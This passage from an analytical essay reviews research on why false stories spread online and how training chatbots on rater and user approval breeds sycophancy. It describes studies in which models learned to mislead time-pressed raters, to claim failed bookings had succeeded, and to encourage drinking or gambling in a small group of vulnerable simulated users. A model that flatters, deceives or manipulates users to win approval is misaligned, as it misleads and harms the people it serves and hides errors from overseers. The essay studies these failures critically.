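Friggeri and colleagues had earlier studied about 4,000 rumours on Facebook. According to a note by Vosoughi and colleagues, that study found that true and false rumours reached similar depths, and that true ones had more shares per rumour. Vosoughi and colleagues object that the study was smaller, ended before false news rose sharply after 2013, and counted shares, which don't necessarily indicate deeper or faster spread. These objections are reasonable, but the conflicting results leave it unclear whether the Twitter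 finding holds on other platforms.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, so "farther", "deeper" and "more broadly" might all describe a single difference in size. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). They drew subsamples of the Twitter data in which true and false cascades had identical sizes. The structural differences disappeared, so the pattern of retweets could not distinguish a false story that had reached 100 people from a true one that had reached the same number. Differences remained when they did the same with videos, images, news and petitions, which shows that the method can detect structural differences.

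In his slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why we would expect this if false stories were simply more infectious, meaning that each person who shares a story leads more people to share it. He and Ugander used standard models of how disease spreads to simulate 30,000 cascades at each of two levels of infectiousness. Higher infectiousness made large cascades more common, but it did not change the shape of cascades of a given size.

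Small differences in infectiousness can produce large differences in cascade size. In the simplest model, each person who shares a story leads $R$ others to share it on average, and a cascade's expected size is $1/(1-R)$ when $R$ is below 1. Cascades of true stories average about 8 users, which corresponds to an $R$ of 0.88. Cascades of false stories average about 43, which corresponds to an $R$ of 0.977. An $R$ only 11% higher therefore makes cascades about five times as large. These values of $R$ are only illustrative, because real users differ hugely in how many followers they have.

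Juul and Ugander's result does not change the central finding that, among disputed claims on Twitter up to 2016, people passed on false ones more readily than true ones. The large differences in reach and speed come largely from repeating that difference over many rounds of sharing. Why people passed on false claims more readily is "still unclear", according to Stanford University.

### What people are thinking about when they share

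*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people share stories for the same social reasons that they gossip, largely regardless of whether the stories are true. Experiments partly support this. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. True headlines were 56 percentage points more likely than false ones to be rated accurate, but only 6 points more likely to be considered for sharing. One false headline was about police arresting over 500 migrants with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 16% rated it accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it.

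Most participants nevertheless said it was important to share only accurate content. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that participants meant this but were thinking about other things, such as pleasing their followers. In a further experiment with 710 people, some participants rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. From the results, the researchers attributed 51% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief, and only 16% to people knowingly sharing something false.

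If inattention to accuracy is the problem, a reminder should help. In two experiments, the gap between sharing of true and false headlines was 2.0 and 2.4 times as large among participants who first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline as among those who didn't. The researchers also asked 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars to rate a headline's accuracy, and the quality of the news sources these users shared improved.

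The size of this effect is disputed. An earlier experiment, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, found that a reminder nearly tripled the gap. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect. After adding 882 more people, they found a small effect. Reminders probably help a little, but it would be unwise to count on them to double the gap.

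Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue instead that people spread misinformation out of habit, because likes and comments train them to share automatically. They report that the 15% of participants with the strongest habits shared 37% of the false headlines in their first study. In their final study, they rewarded some participants for sharing accurately, and they conclude that people can form habits that are sensitive to truth.

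There is reason to be cautious about these results. *Report #12*, a 2025 evaluation by Transparent Replications, found so many problems in the second of the paper's four studies that the evaluators decided not to try to replicate it. One of the four questions about sharing habits had mistakenly asked about reading. The figures for people with weak habits were predictions for a score lower than anyone could get. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the problems are, and the evaluators found fewer in the final study, the one most relevant to rewards.

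Scientists have more reason than Twitter users to check what they pass on, but they may also spread unreliable findings more than reliable ones. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

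Other evidence conflicts with this. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. They found no relation between a paper's estimated replicability and its citation count, though papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The evidence that false findings get more citations is therefore weaker than the evidence that false stories get more retweets, and neither establishes the cause.

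### Outrage, in true stories and false ones

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues examined about a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. They classified links by the quality of the website and did not check each article. In all four of their Twitter datasets, the odds that a reply contained outrage were higher for links from low-quality sources than for links from trustworthy ones, by a factor of 1.9 on average. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares, whether the source was low-quality or trustworthy.

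An experiment with 730 people measured the effects of outrage and falsehood separately, using headlines that fact-checkers had rated individually. Participants were about equally willing to share true and false headlines. They were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, and the increase was similar for true and false ones.

If sources of false stories provoke outrage more often, people who share whatever outrages them will share more false stories even if they don't prefer them, as with the selector in the earlier worked example. Outrage could therefore explain part of the Twitter result, though McLoughlin and colleagues didn't test how much.

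None of these headline experiments found a preference for falsehood, and participants in Pennycook's and Ceylan's slightly favoured true headlines. People may answer surveys more responsibly than they behave on Twitter. The researchers also chose the headlines, whereas stories on Twitter compete for attention, and people who invent stories can adjust them until one spreads. The advantage may therefore be limited to the kinds of false story that people write for an audience, rather than extending to false stories in general.

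### What engagement ranking selects

Social networks use people's reactions to decide what to show them next, which is closer to training a model than retweeting is. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how Twitter did this in February 2023. Its ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it, linger on it or react in other ways. For 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet.

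The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary), and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher overall, by 0.06, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

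Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what users say they want instead of what they click on can therefore remove one bias but strengthen another, the preference for hearing what one already believes. The experiment had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so it may understate what a better ranking could do.

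Northwestern University (2026) reports a more recent experiment with a different remedy, a feed that gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to toxic content. This reduced people's exposure to toxicity without making the platform less enjoyable. Neither anger nor toxicity is a measure of accuracy, though. An angry tweet can be true, and Milli and colleagues didn't check whether the tweets they studied were accurate.

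### From a network to a single reader

A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, who doesn't pass it down a chain of followers. Without that chain, a small preference for false claims can't grow into the enormous cascades in the Twitter study. Several motives for sharing are also weaker. Someone asking about a medicine has no audience to impress or political side to show loyalty to, and usually wants the answer. But they may know too little to spot an error, and no stranger will reply with a link to a fact-check.

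Only the individual reader's choice could carry over from Twitter to language models. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are false, and that readers reward a false answer 1.7 times as readily as a true one, the ratio from Twitter. For every 90 rewards that go to true answers, 17 go to false ones, so 16% of the rewarded answers are false. That is worse than 10%, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 1,649 users and 46,895.

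Repeated training could make the effect compound again. If the model learned to produce the rewarded mixture, and the same readers then judged its new answers, the false share would be 24% after two rounds and 61% after five. This assumes that readers' preferences never change and that nothing else in the training favours accuracy or limits how much the model can change. If chatbot users resembled the participants in Pennycook's experiments, who shared true headlines slightly more often than false ones, the same process would make the model more accurate.

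The outcome also depends on what developers ask users. Pennycook's participants judged the same headlines very differently when asked about accuracy than when asked about sharing. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify a question, so each user decides what to reward.

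## Approval by human raters and the rise of sycophancy

A company can tell paid raters what to look for, including accuracy, which it can't do with users who click a thumbs-up button. But raters often have only a few minutes and no expert knowledge to work out which answer is accurate, so in practice they approve the one that seems right to them.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe how far raters' approval is from what developers want, which is correct answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on raters' judgements.) Experts with no time limit could identify correct answers, but they cost too much to use at scale. Developers therefore rely on ordinary raters with limited time, and the reward model learns to reward errors that these raters miss.

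A slight bias among raters can become a large one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

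Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of these comparisons. The formula in the first section then gives agreeing answers a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points of reward. If every agreeing answer has the same lead, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the training. A lower penalty for moving away from the starting model means a higher $\beta$. A model that initially agreed with 10% of false beliefs would change as follows.

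| Training strength $\beta$ | Share of false beliefs the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |

These strengths are only illustrative. If raters chose the correction 55% of the time instead, a strength of 10 would reduce agreement from 10% to about 1.5%. If the starting model almost never agreed with false beliefs, there would be very little to amplify.

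Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but in the tenth the mistake is so obvious that 99% choose the correction. In log-odds, agreeing answers lead by 0.2 in the first nine and trail by 4.6 in the last, so on average they trail by about 0.3. Light training would then make the model less sycophantic. Strong training might not, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, and a few of those may be flattering. Raters' strong preference for correcting obvious errors therefore does a lot to protect accuracy, and the danger comes from errors they find hard to judge.

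### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user said its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure.

To see whether raters were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance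 of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the user against two truthful replies, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

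The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a flat denial is a poor answer even when it is true. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the sycophantic replies still had an advantage because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. If raters reward corrections that come with reasons, training on their approval may usefully teach a model to explain its answers, but it will do less to protect users from misconceptions that the raters share.

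Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms they measured, but some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so raters' approval can't be the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues later found a likely reason for such mixed results. They took factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion or unjustified challenge, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so the overall effect of a single reward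 model can depend on what users ask.

Users are often right, so a preference for agreeable answers may partly be a preference for true ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate these two preferences. They had a language model grade about 42,000 examples on how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The examples came from the HH-RLHF dataset, public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and the Community Alignment dataset, which has choices by annotators in five countries.

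| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right, but it varied by dataset when the user was wrong. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do, both of which developers can influence.

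Replacing human raters with an automated judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with those values played down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

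### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also approve mistakes when nobody in the conversation has an opinion on the subject. Wen and colleagues tested this with reading and programming tasks whose correct answers they could establish independently.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after training.

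The researchers trained the reading model separately against two reward models, one built from earlier judgements of the same kind of task and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to build a reward model. A pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the official set.

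| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A reader guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

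The models also invented evidence before training, but their inventions were more convincing afterwards. One answer supported a false conclusion with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Programs written by the trained models were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to find.

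These results are in serious doubt as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, they add that they do not dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

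Wen's figures are useful evidence that experienced people working under time pressure will approve a lot of wrong answers, but weak evidence that normal training on approval teaches models to exploit this. The raters made these mistakes whatever caused the models to write as they did.

### When claims stop following the facts

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because its training has rewarded saying something else. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true.

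Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant has information about the cheapest product that lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or omits it. The researchers ran 1,200 scenarios in all three versions and compared models before and after training for user satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta.

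| What the assistant was told | Claimed the feature was present, before → after | Said it was uncertain, before → after | Claimed it was absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Nothing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Averaged over the three versions, the share of answers that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. The share rose when the news was good but fell sharply otherwise.

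Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, a measure of how closely two sets of categories go together. For a table with three rows and three columns, it is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the claims had nothing to do with the facts. V is 0 if there is no connection, and 1 if knowing the facts would let us predict the claim every time. It fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after. V doesn't measure honesty, since an assistant that reliably said the opposite of what it was told would also score 1.

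A fall in V could mean that training had damaged the model's grasp of the facts. To check, the researchers asked the model about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question. They treated the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief, then calculated the correlation $r$ between these beliefs and its claims to customers. Their "Bullshit Index" is $1-|r|$. A score near 1 means that the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A model scores near 0 if it consistently says what it believes, even when its beliefs are wrong, or if it consistently says the opposite.

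The index rose by about 0.29 after training, but the model's beliefs did not seem to have become less accurate. Liang and colleagues therefore infer that the model still had the information but was less committed to reporting it.

This inference is reasonable, but it relies on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief. "Indifference" is also a little too strong, because the trained model still claimed the feature more often when it was present (98%) than when it was absent (68%). The shop setting also created an unusually strong incentive to say "yes", because the customer always hoped for that answer. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of training increased four types of misleading language by about 8% to 10% each, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop.

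One of those types is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering harmed shoppers' decisions more than the other types did. A measure of accuracy would not detect it, because the statements are true.

### People like to hear that they were right

Many questions to chatbots have no official answer to check against, such as who was at fault in a quarrel the user describes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied questions like this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, and report that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

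Taken literally, that is a relative increase, so if humans affirm 39% of actions, models would affirm about 58%. The gap in the detailed results is much larger. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human rate was 39%, while the rates for the 11 models ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, according to a table in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. On average, the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher than the human rate, or 2.2 times as high.

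The figure of 49 is probably the average of the results from three datasets: the 48-point gap, a 51% affirmation rate for Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and a 47% rate for statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature. Only the 48-point gap compares models with a human rate that could have varied. The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, and they give no human rate for the harmful actions. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a news report on the study, repeats "49 percent more often" but describes the chart of general advice in percentage points.

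The 87% figure leaves out every answer that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which was most of them. Of all the human answers, 12% explicitly approved of the user's action, compared with 11% to 40% for the various models. The difference is clearer in disapproval, which appeared in 19% of human answers and only 2% to 7% of the models'. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than most people would be with a friend. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

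Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite in both cases. People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more strongly that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments used written scenarios and showed the same pattern. Making the replies sound friendlier didn't change people's judgement of who was right, though this may not hold for models trained to be warm.

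People rated approving answers higher than disapproving ones, so a company that trained on these ratings would reward approval. But no version gave a balanced answer, so the experiments can't show whether people prefer flattery to fair advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. They argue that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and they didn't train any models on the ratings.

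### Votes on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which companies use in their advertising. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are untrained and may spend only a minute on a comparison. Voters also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a person who asks a question based on a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. They suggest having someone other than the asker rate the answers.

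The best-known case of a company tuning a model for these votes is from April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised a very high leaderboard position for one of them, Maverick. But the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Later, the version Meta had released to the public ranked far lower. The site's operators published a sample of the votes and said that style and tone had been an important factor.

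The episode shows how much a company can gain by tuning a model for voters, but not how this affects accuracy. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and the votes don't show whether the winning answers were true. A cheerful answer with emojis isn't necessarily false or sycophantic.

### Towards the user's beliefs, or away from them

Sycophantic and sensational answers can both please readers at the expense of accuracy, but they pull in opposite directions, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. If a user believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a sycophantic answer would agree, while a sensational one might claim that it prevents arthritis. The evidence supports neither claim, and a reward that favoured one of these answers would tend to penalise the other.

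Sycophancy and a reward for novelty also reduce accuracy for different users. A model that always agreed with its users would be exactly as accurate as they are, so someone who was right 70% of the time would get answers that were 70% accurate. Sycophancy does not reduce accuracy where the user is already right. A reward for novelty could help users who are wrong, since a correction is news to them, but it is riskier for well-informed users because they already expect the true answer.

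Shapira and colleagues describe the raters' bias as "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate". A sycophantic model can tell one user that a policy works and the next that it fails, without preferring the more dramatic claim. Tests of sycophancy therefore change what the user says and check whether the answer changes too. A model that invented astonishing facts for everyone, whatever they believed, could pass such a test. To detect it, researchers would have to check the facts and measure how surprising the answers were, and none of the experiments on raters' approval described here did both.

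An answer can also be both sycophantic and sensational. Galtung and Ruge argued that news has to be surprising within what its audience already finds plausible, and the same could be true of a chatbot's answers. Someone who suspects a cover-up may be most pleased by a shocking new detail that confirms the suspicion. A rater's vote for that answer would not show whether the rater preferred it for its sycophantic conclusion or its sensational details.

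## Training on the reactions of live users

Users judge answers to their own questions, while paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's. Users' messages also give the model a good deal of information about who they are, whereas it usually has none about paid raters. Users react only when they choose to, and most messages get no reaction. Companies still want these reactions because they cost little to collect and may show how to bring users back.

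### Picking the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, published an early attempt in 2023. Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. A much smaller reward model then scored four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. They did not retrain GPT-J itself on users' reactions.

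The researchers trained three of these reward models on the app's logs. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Each version went to a separate group of new users for thirty days, and another group had no reward model. Retention is the share of users who were chatting on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

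| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have come back on day 30, a 30.3% increase raises that to about 13%. Chai didn't publish the absolute rates. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain.

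The researchers measured retention as an outcome but did not train on it, though people sometimes describe the work that way. Retention labels take thirty days to arrive and are expensive to collect. The labels they did use were poor substitutes for one another. The reward that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, perhaps because people also write more when a chatbot frustrates them.

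Star ratings were less useful still. Users gave the top mark, four stars, in 84% of their ratings. A reward model that predicted top marks lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Most of the information was in the low ratings. That is mildly encouraging for accuracy, since users who noticed an error would show it by giving a low rating.

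Chai's chatbot itself never changed, so the reward model could only pick among replies the chatbot might have sent anyway. Increasing the number of candidate replies from four to sixteen made the selection stronger and lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. But it also cost more and risked slower replies, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. The experiments didn't measure accuracy, but they showed that an inexpensive signal and a small reward model could change users' behavior a lot.

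### What happens if a few users reward the wrong thing

Training the chatbot itself on reactions removes Chai's limit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users, because using real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

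The booking assistant is the most relevant to accuracy of the four settings. A user asks for a flight or a table, the assistant tries to book it, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

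The first of these is a false claim, but not a sensational one. It earns a good rating because the user rates the conversation before arriving at the airport. A reward based on immediate reactions will have this problem wherever users learn the truth only after they react, even if they don't like falsehoods.

Williams and colleagues then used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This could stop the assistant from lying about bookings, which a fact-checker would have recorded as an improvement. But the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

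In another setting, users described a problem such as drinking or gambling to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The profiles of these 2% described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in these users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when their profiles did not call them gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from other users.

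The reward encourages this because a chatbot can please more users by treating them differently. If 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and two reward encouragement, a chatbot that treats everyone alike can please at most 98, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, and the reward doesn't penalize this. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the individual rater.

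Ordinary tests are also bad at finding this behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, about 20 in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would involve one, so even if the model misbehaved in all of them, its average score would move by only two percentage points. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

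The 2% is an assumption. The researchers wrote the simulated users so that some would reward bad behaviour, and they concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially one in which users are happier after taking harmful advice. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave ratings like these, which seems plausible, but nobody has measured how many do. Their experiments show that a reward can do damage even when it isn't wrong on average. The same thing happened with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

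### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users and then released it to real users, which the earlier studies had not done. Only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart reaction.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active in the second week. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions to the chatbot was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that the reactions affect retention, since people who enjoy chatting to a machine may both give hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives.

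The researchers trained the reward model on a million conversations, chosen so that messages with hearts made up 10% of the examples. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated closely (0.95) with how often users gave those versions hearts.

They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this score, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

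| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so a 28% increase is 280 extra hearts per million messages, and more than 99.8% of messages still got none. For the smaller increase, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so the increase could be close to zero. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may send dozens.

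Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If the scores are on the scale of the formula in the first section, a drop of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original model's answer to the heart-trained model's about 56% of the time. A drop of 0.07 means about 52%, which is close to an even split.

The reward model's average score rose by about 18% and 33%, more than the hearts did. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but a gap like this is what we would expect from training against an imperfect score, because some of the predicted improvement isn't real.

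### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The repetitive farewells that Han and colleagues saw arose because messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model picked up this association, and the chatbot learned from the reward model to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. In another, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

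Both heart-trained models also ended their messages with about half as many follow-up questions. A question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps a conversation going, and users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending.

The goodbyes can't account for much of the rise in hearts, though. At the higher weight, an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye", or about 21,000 in every million. If each was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, that would add about 21 hearts per million messages, out of a total rise of 280. Han and colleagues think the rest came mainly from tone, since the models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Looking for reward hacking by eye can therefore mislead, because the pattern everybody noticed here was a small part of the change.

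Chai rewarded replies that kept the conversation going, and conversations got longer. When Meta rewarded replies that users marked with a heart, its chatbot tried to end conversations. Both are engagement signals, so any claim about how rewarding engagement changes a model, such as making it clingy or sensational, should specify which signal was rewarded.

### What hearts had to do with facts

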